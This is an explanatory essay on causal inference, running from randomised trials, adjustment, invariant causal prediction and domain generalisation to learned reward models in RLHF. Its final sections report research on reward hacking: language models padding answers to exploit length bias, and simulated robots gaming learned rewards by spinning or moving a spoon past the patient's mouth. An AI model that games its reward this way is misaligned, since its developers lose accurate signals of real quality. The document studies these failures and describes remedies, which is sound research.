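Researchers who infer causal graphs from observations often assume that two paths never cancel exactly, as they did in one version of the overtime example. This assumption looks very weak. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that people sometimes justify an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a negligible part of all possible models. That argument is less reassuring for systems built to cancel disturbances, such as thermostats. Even if paths never cancel exactly, according to *The Causal Description Gap* (2026), observations alone can narrow the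 possibilities only to a group of graphs that they cannot tell apart. M → G and G → M belong to the same group.

### Randomised experiments

A coin flip can supply the missing knowledge. If Z stands for all the common causes and M may itself affect G, the earlier formulas for seeing and doing become

Seeing: P(g | m) = Σ_z P(g | m, z) · P(z | m)

Doing: P(g | do(m)) = Σ_z P(g | m, z) · P(z)

When M is assigned at random, Z has the same distribution in both groups, so P(z | m) = P(z) and the lines agree. This holds for every common cause, including those nobody has thought of.

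Bareinboim and colleagues give an example where a trial would reverse the conclusion drawn from observing who takes a drug and who survives. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All of them survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Of the other patients, none survive with the drug and 30% survive without it. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant people have. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, against 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

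The doctors in the example are not making a mistake, since the drug helps most of the people they give it to. A trial's average result would make the drug look bad, but its results broken down by blood pressure would show whom to treat.

Randomisation assumes that people mostly follow their assigned treatment and that the assignment doesn't affect the outcome by another route, such as the placebo effect. Applying the result elsewhere also assumes that the people and the intervention there resemble those in the trial, which was the problem with applying CAST to other heart patients.

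### Adjusting for common causes

Without an experiment, a researcher can try to apply the "doing" formula to ordinary records by comparing cases that have the same value of Z but different values of M, then averaging the results, weighted by how common each value of Z is in the whole population. Pearl called this the back-door formula because it deals with paths that enter M from behind, through an arrow pointing into it. The variables in Z must block every such path between M and G, and none of them may be an effect of M. At each value of Z, there must also be cases with each value of M to compare.

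Z doesn't have to include the common cause. In the drug example, resistance affects who gets the drug only through blood pressure, so adjusting for blood pressure gives the correct 25% and 40% even if nobody has measured resistance.

A well-known example is the 1986 kidney stone study by Charig, Webb and colleagues, *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*. A treatment succeeded if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes stones through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Statistics teachers usually quote the split by stone size below, whose counts add up to the paper's totals.

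| | Open surgery | Percutaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |
| Adjusted for stone size | 83% | 78% |

Open surgery did better with small stones and with large ones, but worse overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and 75% of the surgical patients had them, against 23% of the others. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the back-door formula gives

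Open surgery: 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% ≈ 83%

Percutaneous: 0.51 × 87% + 0.49 × 69% ≈ 78%

Assuming stone size is the only common cause of treatment and success, these are the success rates each treatment would have if every patient received it.

The same counts could support the opposite conclusion. Suppose patients had been assigned to treatments by coin flip, and the rows showed mild and severe inflammation a week later instead of small and large stones. Surgery would then have caused severe inflammation in 75% of patients, and the other treatment in 23%. We should then compare the overall success rates, 78% for surgery and 83% for the other treatment, because causing inflammation is one of the ways surgery makes success less likely, and adjusting for inflammation would hide that effect. We can't tell from the table which story is true. We adjust for stone size because we know that patients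 had their stones before treatment.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event changes the proxy for reasons unrelated to the goal, much as a coin flip would. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genes in this way. A new law or an arbitrary cut-off date can also serve this purpose.

In the overtime model, the effect of overtime on profit is −0.2, though the fitted slope is +0.3. Suppose some towns pass a law that cuts average overtime by 1, and demand is the same there as elsewhere. Average profit in those towns will be 0.2 higher than elsewhere. Dividing the difference in profit by the difference in overtime gives the correct effect, 0.2 / −1 = −0.2, without measuring demand.

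This requires that the law affect profit only through overtime and that the towns with the law not differ in other causes of profit. Small violations can bias the estimate a lot. If towns with higher demand were more likely to pass the law, so that average demand was 0.5 higher in towns with the law, overtime would be only 0.5 lower in those towns and profit would be 0.6 higher. The estimate would then be −1.2, six times the true effect. Nobody could detect the error from records of overtime and profit alone.

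### How often adjusted studies agree with trials

Researchers have studied many medical questions with both trials and observational data, so we can check how well adjustment works. The latest comparison from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, is *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs* (Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024). Its main analysis combines 34 reviews, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies. For each review, Toews and colleagues divided the effect found in trials by the effect found in observational studies. For example, if a treatment multiplies the risk of a bad outcome by 0.81 in trials and by 0.75 in observational studies, the ratio is 1.08.

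The average ratio was also 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15), so the two kinds of study differed little on average. Some observational studies compare similar patients by using propensity scores, which estimate a patient's probability of getting the treatment from the patient's characteristics. The seven reviews whose observational studies used these scores had an average ratio of 1.00 (0.86 to 1.17), compared with 1.07 (1.03 to 1.11) without them. This difference is consistent with adjustment helping, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that it does. Toews and colleagues have little confidence in the overall average, partly because only 11 of the 47 reviews they found had a low risk of bias.

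Someone deciding about a single treatment needs to know how far a single comparison can be from that average. If trials find half the effect that observational studies do on one question and twice the effect on another, the average ratio is 1, but both observational answers are badly wrong. In 10 of the 28 pairs that Toews and colleagues could inspect, the two kinds of study probably found effects in opposite directions, though all the confidence intervals overlapped. They estimate that the ratio for a new comparison could plausibly be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.44. So if observational studies suggest that a treatment lowers a risk by 20%, trials might find anything from a 35% reduction to a 15% increase.

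Drug studies show the same pattern. *Treatment effects in randomized and nonrandomized studies of pharmacological interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of study in 346 meta-analyses, which pool the results of other studies. It found no consistent difference on average, though in 37.6% of the meta-analyses the two kinds would have led to different conclusions about the drug. Some of this is chance, since small studies often disagree, but in 15.6% of the meta-analyses the disagreement was larger than chance would explain.

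Finding no significant difference between observational studies and trials can also be misleading. *Systematic differences in effect estimates between observational studies and randomized control trials* found none in 48 of 56 meta-analyses on kidney disease, but half of the 56 included three trials or fewer, which may be too few to reveal even a large difference.

The essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* is much more pessimistic, arguing that even the best correlational research struggles to beat a coin flip at predicting the results of experiments. It cites a comparison of estimates for government jobs programmes, in which 0 of 12 estimates for one programme and 4 of 12 for another came reasonably close to the randomised result. It argues that this happens because, as a causal network grows, indirect connections between variables multiply much faster than useful causal paths, though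 it acknowledges having no proof of this.

The essay and the Cochrane review partly cover different things. Toews and colleagues compared studies of treatments, which someone had usually thought promising enough to test in a trial, and excluded studies of risk factors. Their average is therefore weak evidence about a proxy chosen because it correlates with the goal, as HDL does with healthy hearts. For proxies like that, the essay's pessimism seems more accurate, though it is based on a handful of examples.

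### Causes that nobody measured

Adjustment can only deal with common causes that someone has thought of and recorded, and a poor measurement of one may not be enough. Suppose a researcher studying overtime adjusts for a survey of demand, which equals true demand plus an error with the same variance as demand. After this adjustment, overtime is still correlated with demand, so the estimated effect falls only from +0.3 to about +0.13, while the true effect is −0.2. The estimate would have the right sign only if the variance of the survey's error were less than a third of the variance of demand.

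If the estimate changes a lot when the researcher controls for a rough measure of a common cause, a better measure would probably change it further. If the estimate barely changes, the researcher may still have missed the common cause that matters.

### Trials that are too small or too short

A randomised trial avoids this problem but may still miss an effect on the real goal. CAST needed only about 1,500 patients to detect the harm from two of its drugs because they caused almost five extra deaths per 100 people. By a standard rule of thumb, if 3.5% of untreated patients die, a trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting one extra death per 100, and about four times as many to detect an effect half that size. A small trial that finds no significant difference in deaths may therefore provide very little evidence about whether a treatment kills people.

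A trial can also be too short to measure the outcome that matters. Toews and colleagues point out that observational studies often follow people for longer than trials do, and may record more events for that reason. The kidney-stone study judged success after three months, but a patient might also want to know whether the stones would come back. An internet company that randomly shows visitors one of two pages for two weeks can learn which gets more clicks, but not which will keep more readers next year. If the company uses clicks to predict next year's readership, it is treating clicks as a surrogate endpoint, and randomising the pages doesn't show that clicks are a good one.

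## Does stability across conditions mark a robust lever?

A company that can't run a two-year trial may still have records from several countries, or from before and after a change in its market, that it can use to look for a lever. Researchers call the settings they compare environments. If mechanisms are separate, as Pearl assumes, the mechanism linking a goal G to its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, whereas a mere correlation may shift. Staying the same in this way is called invariance, and it is close to what Haavelmo called autonomy.

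Suppose X1 is how long a pupil studies, G is what the pupil knows and X2 is a test score. The graph is X1 → G → X2, with

X1 = noise

G = X1 + noise

X2 = G + noise

Every noise term has variance 1. A second school is the same except that pupils differ more in how long they study, so X1 has variance 4. The covariance of X1 and G equals the variance of X1, so the slope of G on X1 is 1 at both schools. The slope of G on X2 is Var(G) / (Var(G) + 1), which is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 at the first school and 5/6 ≈ 0.83 at the second.

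Both schools use the same test, and knowledge produces scores by the same rule at each. But pupils at the second school differ more in what they know, so luck accounts for less of the difference between two scores, and a high score is better evidence of knowledge. The inference from score to knowledge changes because it also depends on how much knowledge varies.

### Can mechanisms always change one at a time?

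Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, describes a mechanism as a set of parts whose behaviour follows generalisations that are invariant under interventions. It must also be possible, in principle, to change how one part behaves independently of the others. Woodward treats invariance as a matter of degree, so a generalisation can be causal even if it survives only some interventions on the cause. The wider the range it survives, the more useful it is for control. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is heavy enough to deform it, and within that range anyone can use the proportion to set the spring's length. The slope of 0.67 between scores and knowledge has no such range, because even a small change to a mark does not change knowledge.

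The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that causes can't always be changed one at a time. In *Modularity* (2001), she calls a system modular if each effect in it has a cause that affects nothing else in the system. She gives a toaster as an example of a system that isn't modular. When the toast is done, a lever moves, which both pushes up the rack and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so while the toaster works as designed, nothing can move the rack alone. If every causal system were modular, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, or seal a device so that opening the cover disturbs all its parts at once. Cartwright sees no reason to think such devices are impossible, or to deny that one thing causes another inside them.

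An obvious reply is that someone could unbolt the rack, and Woodward's phrase "in principle" leaves room for this. Cartwright anticipates a similar reply. She thinks the bolts are part of the reason the toaster has its causal laws, and that counting them as one more cause inside the toaster confuses these two roles. She criticised Daniel Hausman and Woodward's 1999 article defending modularity. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), they concede that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct it, though some of her criticisms don't persuade them.

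Both sides have a point for someone choosing what to push on. Unbolting the rack would confirm that the lever moves it, but it wouldn't give the owner of an intact toaster a way to raise the rack without breaking the circuit. People usually have to push on intact systems, so they need to know the effect of everything the push changes. Torcetrapib raised HDL, for example, but patients couldn't take it without also getting its other effects.

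Cartwright also shows that testing a cause doesn't require modularity. Suppose a push raises M by 2 and G by 5, and we know that it adds 1 to G by a route that bypasses M. Then each unit of M adds (5 − 1) / 2 = 2 to G. A modular system is easier to work with only because the amount to subtract is zero, and we still have to know that it is zero.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns invariance into a statistical procedure that needs data from at least two environments. The researcher doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, as long as the goal's own mechanism is the same in all of them.

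She chooses an error rate α, such as 5%. She fits a regression for the goal on every possible set of predictors, including the empty set, and tests whether the coefficients and the size of the errors are the same in every environment. She discards the sets that fail and reports the variables that appear in every remaining set.

With plenty of data from the two schools, the tests would come out like this:

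| Predictors of knowledge | First school | Second school | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 5 | No |
| Study | 1 × study, error variance 1 | 1 × study, error variance 1 | Yes |
| Score | 0.67 × score, error variance 0.67 | 0.83 × score, error variance 0.83 | No |
| Study and score | 0.5 × study + 0.5 × score, error variance 0.5 | 0.5 × study + 0.5 × score, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

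Study appears in both surviving sets and the score in only one, so the method reports study. Its guarantee is

P(every reported variable is a direct cause of the goal) ≥ 1 − α

The proof has two steps. The set of true direct causes is one of the sets tested, and because it is invariant, the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. Whenever the test does not reject it, any variable that appears in every remaining set must be a true direct cause.

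The last row of the table shows that stability alone does not identify a lever. The score has a coefficient of 0.5 at both schools, but it is an effect of knowledge, so raising it directly would not raise knowledge. The coefficient is stable because neither school changed the test. At a third school with careless marking, where the noise in the score has variance 4, the best rule would be 0.8 × study + 0.2 × score, and the set's coefficients would no longer be stable.

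The method errs toward reporting too few causes. With a single environment, no relation can differ between environments, so the empty set survives and the method reports nothing. The same happens if the schools differ only in how carefully they mark, because knowledge then has the same distribution at each. For linear models with bell-curve noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can find every direct cause if each variable except the goal is disturbed alone in some environment. For some graphs, one disturbance in the right place is enough.

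A change to the goal's own mechanism breaks the guarantee. If teachers at the second school were better, pupils there would learn more from an hour of study, and even the true set would look unstable. A hidden common cause can have the same effect. Often every set then fails and the method reports nothing, which is unhelpful but not false. Sometimes a wrong set survives. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the reported variables would still, with high probability, be direct or indirect causes of the goal rather than effects of it. Reporting an indirect cause is a mild error for someone looking for a lever, since pushing on it usually moves the goal too.

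In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, the method wrongly identified a cause in no more than about 5% of data sets, as designed. Every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But the method was the best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 settings, while a competing method that uses noise that doesn't follow a bell curve was best in 54.

Peters and colleagues also used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. One gene's activity varied more in the altered strains than in the ordinary samples. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene became a candidate cause of the first. Testing every possible set of genes is impossible, since even 20 genes form more than a million sets. So they chose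 ten possible causes for each gene and tested sets of up to three.

### Invariant risk minimisation

This procedure needs a list of variables such as study time and test scores. A photograph comes as pixels, so a system has to learn for itself which features to use. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such cases. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a simple classifier β turns the features into a prediction. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the objective as

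minimise (1/E) Σ_e R^e(Φ, β), where β must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e

Here E is the number of environments and R^e is the average loss in environment e. Suppose cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass, but more often on some farms than on others. The best weight to give to grass then differs between farms, so a single classifier that relies on grass can't be the best one for all of them. The objective is hard to solve exactly, so in practice engineers add a penalty:

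(1/E) Σ_e [R^e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R^e(Φ, β)‖²]

The gradient ∇_β R^e measures how much a small change in β would reduce the loss in that environment. It is zero when β is already the best classifier there. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the school example, IRM would choose differently from invariant causal prediction. The rule that uses both study and test score is the best rule based on those two features at both schools, and its error variance is half that of the rule that uses study alone. IRM would therefore use the test score until its training data included an environment where something had disturbed the test.

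Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out how many environments this takes. In their model, invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of environmental features to the label varies. If the features combine linearly and there are more environments than environmental features, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features. If there are no more environments than environmental features, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor that uses *only* environmental features has a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Images may have many environmental features, and a data set may cover only a few environments.

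For non-linear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor in training. In environments that differ enough from those in training, it behaves like an ordinarily trained network, and where the environmental correlations reverse, it is wrong almost every time. The construction shows that the objective allows such a network, but it doesn't show that training would find one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found failures on very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated IRM. The practical form of IRM can miss the natural invariance and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

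*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) provides the strongest empirical evidence against these methods. Because earlier papers had used inconsistent experimental conditions, it introduced DomainBed, a test bed with seven data sets and nine algorithms. When carefully implemented, ordinary training, which only minimises average error on all the data, matched the best results on every data set.

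### Causal features against all features

A method like IRM may fail because it doesn't find the causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) instead picked the causes by hand. Their 16 prediction tasks, from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, had data from different groups, such as patients of different races. For each task, they used published research to mark the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also marked a wider set of "arguably causal" features, such as obesity for diabetes, where influence could run both ways. They then trained many types of model on some groups and tested them on others.

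In all 16 tasks, the models with every available feature had the highest accuracy, or tied for it within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Their accuracy also fell less on the new groups than that of models with only the causal features, and the difference was clear in seven tasks. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

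The causal lists were short. For predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt marked only five of 7,491 features as causal. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome every time. Having fewer features, and so less information, explains part of the result. It can't explain all of it, because the arguably causal lists were much longer and the models using them still never performed best.

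Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, revisited the three tasks with the widest gaps. Many features marked as causal had relations to the outcome that changed a lot between groups, while many non-causal features had stable ones. In the income task, place of birth and race were among the "causal" features that shifted most. The relations should be stable if the features are the true and complete causes, so either Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features or unmeasured variables affected both feature and outcome.

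This weakens the result as a test of causal theory, but Nastl and Hardt said they were challenging how realistic the theory's assumptions are. People who build predictors also have to choose features from published research, and will probably make similar mistakes.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome depends on a "causal" feature and several others. When the other features' relation to the outcome reverses in the test data, the model that uses only the causal feature performs best. Taken literally, though, their equation makes the other features causes too, with effects that change sign. The simulation therefore shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes.

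Rojas-Carulla (2015) proves in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that predicting from an invariant set of features is optimal when an adversary picks the new environment. Most new environments are milder than this worst case. In the school example, the rule that uses both study and score has an error variance of 0.5, against 1 for study alone. If the test were less reliable at a new school, the rule with both would still predict better until the variance of the noise in the score had tripled. If high scores came to indicate ignorance (X2 = −G + noise), the error variance of the rule with both would be 3.5.

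*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training still often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, the invariant features may predict poorly in the new environment. In the paper's example, a model has to diagnose skin cancer in a new group of patients with different skin tones. Using only the causes of the disease would be safe but weak. One symptom looks different in the new group, but another may look the same, and using that one would then help.

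A few diagnosed patients from the new group can be enough to show which model to use. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that if the candidate models' errors in the new group differ by Δ, the number of patients needed grows in proportion to 1/Δ. No method can reliably choose with fewer. Ordinary cross-validation, which compares the models on held-out cases, may need a number that grows with 1/Δ². Large differences between groups tend to make Δ large, so causal knowledge helps most when the new group is very different from the old one.

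### Predicting elsewhere and pushing

None of these comparisons tested whether changing a feature would change the outcome. In five of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, some features were *effects* of the outcome, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five. In the diabetes task, these effects included high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease. Diabetes raises the risk of all three in every group, so they help to predict it in a group the model has never seen. Lowering a patient's blood pressure may protect her heart, but it won't cure her diabetes.

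The poor accuracy of the causal features also isn't evidence that they are poor levers, since a feature can have a real effect and still correlate weakly with the outcome. Knowing whether someone used to smoke is little help in predicting whether they have diabetes now, but a campaign against smoking might still prevent some cases.

A stable relation between a proxy and a goal is evidence about pushing on the proxy only if something in the data changed the proxy by a route that didn't run through the goal or a common cause of both. Careless marking changes test scores in this way, and statins and inherited variants do the same to LDL cholesterol. A barometer probably predicts storms about as well in Norway as in Portugal, and a century of records from both would show a very stable relation. But those records wouldn't show whether holding up the needle prevents storms, because they contain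 no days on which someone did so.

### Changes that nobody has tried

Every test of invariance covers only some changes, and the statin trials did not cover torcetrapib. Even a real cause may have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may improve teaching in Tennessee but do much less in California, and that social scientists expect such variation. They cite Cartwright's argument that causal regularities often hold more narrowly than people think.

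A causal relationship that is stable across conditions can still fail under a large enough push. Suppose a field yields 10 kg more grain for each kilogram of fertiliser up to 150 kg per hectare, and loses 5 kg for each kilogram above that. Farmers in ten regions use between 50 and 120 kg. Their soils and weather differ, but the slope is 10 in every region, and fertiliser causes the gain. A ministry that orders an increase from 120 to 300 kg would expect 1,800 kg more grain per hectare. It would gain 300 kg from the first 30 kg of extra fertiliser and lose 750 kg from the rest, so the harvest would fall by 450 kg. Data from another hundred regions would not have revealed the problem if farmers there also stayed below 150 kg. Garrabrant calls this extremal Goodhart.

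A push can also be large because many people make it at once. One school district that cuts its class sizes can hire good teachers from its neighbours. If a whole state cuts class sizes, it may have to hire many people who have never taught. The effect measured in one district might be correct, and stable across a dozen similar districts, but still be wrong for the state. The ministry could at least raise fertiliser use by 20 kg a year and measure the slope again after each harvest, so that it would find the turning point after losing a little grain.

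## Do learned reward models reward correlates of quality?

Companies train chatbots partly by pushing on a proxy that another network has learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the scores of two answers predict which one people will prefer:

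P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In the second stage, a language model (a network that writes text) answers questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting behaviour. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, skips this training. It has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

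A reward model learns from records of people's choices, so it uses any feature that helps to predict them, whether or not that feature is why people chose. Suppose raters care only about how informative an answer is, G. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length is L = G + noise. The model's imperfect reading of the content is S = G + noise. If G and both noise terms are independent with variance 1, the best estimate of G is (S + L) / 3. Using length cuts the variance of the error from 1/2 to 1/3, so training gives length some weight. But padding an answer with 3 more units of length then raises its score by 1 without making it more informative. Length would get no weight if the model could read G without error.

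*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case. A hidden variable affects both content quality and response length, but preferences depend only on content. The learned reward still gives weight to length, so padding a response is enough on its own to raise its reward.

Raters may also like long answers for their own sake. Length is then a real cause of their preference, and a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores predicts that preference correctly, though its scores may not reflect what makes an answer good.

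### A hypothetical example from OpenAI

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also uses answer length as its hypothetical example of causal Goodhart, with informativeness as the common cause of length and quality. It uses length to illustrate extremal Goodhart too, where longer answers are better within the training data but stop being better beyond it.

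Their experiments used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the researchers then optimised against a small model while tracking the large model's score. That score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted well:

true score = d (α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, α governs the early rise, and β governs the later fall. If the proxy differed from the goal only by independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would keep rising by a fixed share of the proxy's rise, Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise)). Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, and the early shortfall to regressional Goodhart.

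They expect a causal failure to look like the regressional one. This is plausible, because a language model that learns to write slightly better and much longer answers will also raise the true score by only a fraction of the proxy's rise. If so, we can't tell from the two curves how much of the shortfall is noise and how much is padding. The set-up also treats the large model's judgements as correct by definition, so it can't detect a preference for length that the large model picked up from human raters.

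### Selecting from which answers?

Garrabrant's rule that selection avoids causal Goodhart seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' example, where selecting answers by length causes the failure. Both can be right, depending on which answers one selects from.

In the example with S and L, answers that score 1 have an average informativeness of 1 in the population the reward model learned from. Picking high-scoring answers from that population therefore yields, on average, the informativeness that the score predicts, even though part of the score comes from length.

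When one language model answers the same question many times, its answers may differ a lot in length but little in informativeness, because the model knows roughly the same things each time. If the standard deviation of G is 0.2 instead of 1, and the noise is unchanged, an answer that scores 1 above the average is only about 0.11 more informative. Most of the expected gain disappears even without padding, because the correlation came from a population in which informativeness varied much more. Garrabrant's rule holds only when the selection is from the population in which the correlation was measured.

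Reinforcement learning goes beyond selection. Each round starts as selection, since the language model writes some answers and training reinforces the ones that score better. But training reinforces habits, such as ending with a summary, that lengthen answers to every question, and the next round selects from these longer answers. After thousands of rounds, the model writes answers that would almost never have occurred at the start, and their length no longer depends on how much there is to say, so training has intervened on length relative to the original data.

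### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the rise in reward during training came from longer answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with machine-generated preferences. They grouped answers of similar length (within 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained the model on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. For another comparison, they had the model from before reward training write eight answers and kept the longest.

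| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The win rates measure how often simulated raters, themselves language models, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from writing longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths, but even in a run with a stronger penalty on drift, only 15.1% of the gain came from something other than length.

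These shares describe where the reward came from, not whether the answers improved. If longer answers also said more, some of the "length" gain was real. The last two rows suggest that length is not simply useless. Keeping the longest of eight answers helped only on Stack, but training on length alone did about as well as the learned reward on all three.

The simulated raters may simply favor long answers. But Singhal and colleagues found that on WebGPT and RLCD, the model trained on length won more often than the longest of eight sampled answers, even though its answers were shorter. They suspect that the penalty on drift discouraged repetition, so the model had to be more descriptive to write longer answers. Without the penalty, the win rates on those two sets fell to 53% and 51%. If training on length did improve the answers, it did so through a side effect on their content.

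The reward models favored longer answers more strongly than the data seemed to justify. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but among eight answers to the same question, reward and length correlated at 0.55 to 0.72. Singhal and colleagues then balanced the data so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the language model's answers became shorter than before training and simulated raters preferred them to the standard model's 57% of the time.

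### Accurate rewards, bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that testing a reward model on pairs it hasn't seen can reveal little about such errors. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. For each task, they recorded a skilled controller with varying amounts of random disturbance, and used the true reward to decide which of two recordings was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons, then trained a robot on the model's scores.

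| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots were good at getting high learned rewards. In the reaching task, the failed behaviour received a learned reward of 45.0, while the behaviour trained on the true reward received 3.4.

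In the recordings, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected how the model scored the recordings, but the reaching robot could spin much faster than anything in them, and it folded its arm and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed features that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, performance improved drastically.

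Removing irrelevant features didn't help the feeding robot, because its mistake involved a real cause of success, the spoon's closeness to the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the reward model learned that a smaller distance in front of the mouth is better. It kept rewarding the movement after the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. This is closer to extremal than to causal Goodhart.

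The reward model may also lack information about something that matters. When the model had no information about the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward, also without information about the food, succeeded 99.0% of the time.

Higher test accuracy did not guarantee better behaviour. Some reward models that ranked 99.5% of validation pairs correctly produced worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and ranked 98.5% correctly. Adding a penalty for leaving the range of the recordings made performance worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too. Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because the failure occurs in them, so we can't infer from the results how common it is. But the comparisons contained no human error, which favoured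 the method. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem reward confusion, a form of the causal confusion that researchers had already found in systems that imitate experts.

### Making scores ignore length

The obvious remedy is to stop paying for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes two simple versions, which it uses as baselines. One subtracts a fixed amount per character. The other estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts all of it. The earlier example shows how this can go wrong:

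| Score | Correlation with informativeness in existing answers | Effect of 3 units of padding |
|---|---|---|
| Learned: (S + L) / 3 | 0.82 | +1 |
| Length term removed: S / 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Everything length predicts removed: S / 3 − L / 6 | 0.41 | −0.5 |

We want the middle score for training a writer, although it predicts worse than the learned score, so a developer who chose between them by accuracy on held-out pairs would pick the wrong one. The last score overcorrects for length. Long answers are more informative on average, so subtracting everything that length predicts also removes credit for content, and a writer could then raise the score by cutting text. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* reduces the weight on length to about zero by adjusting for length correctly, in a simulation where length was known to have no effect.

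Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, want a score that would stay the same if only an irrelevant feature of the answer, and whatever depends on it, were different. They can't observe such alternative answers, so they use a weaker condition. They group answers by the feature, such as length, and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. In the example above, the only scores built from S and L that are uncorrelated with length are multiples of the last row, so a strong penalty would overcorrect. A second version applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

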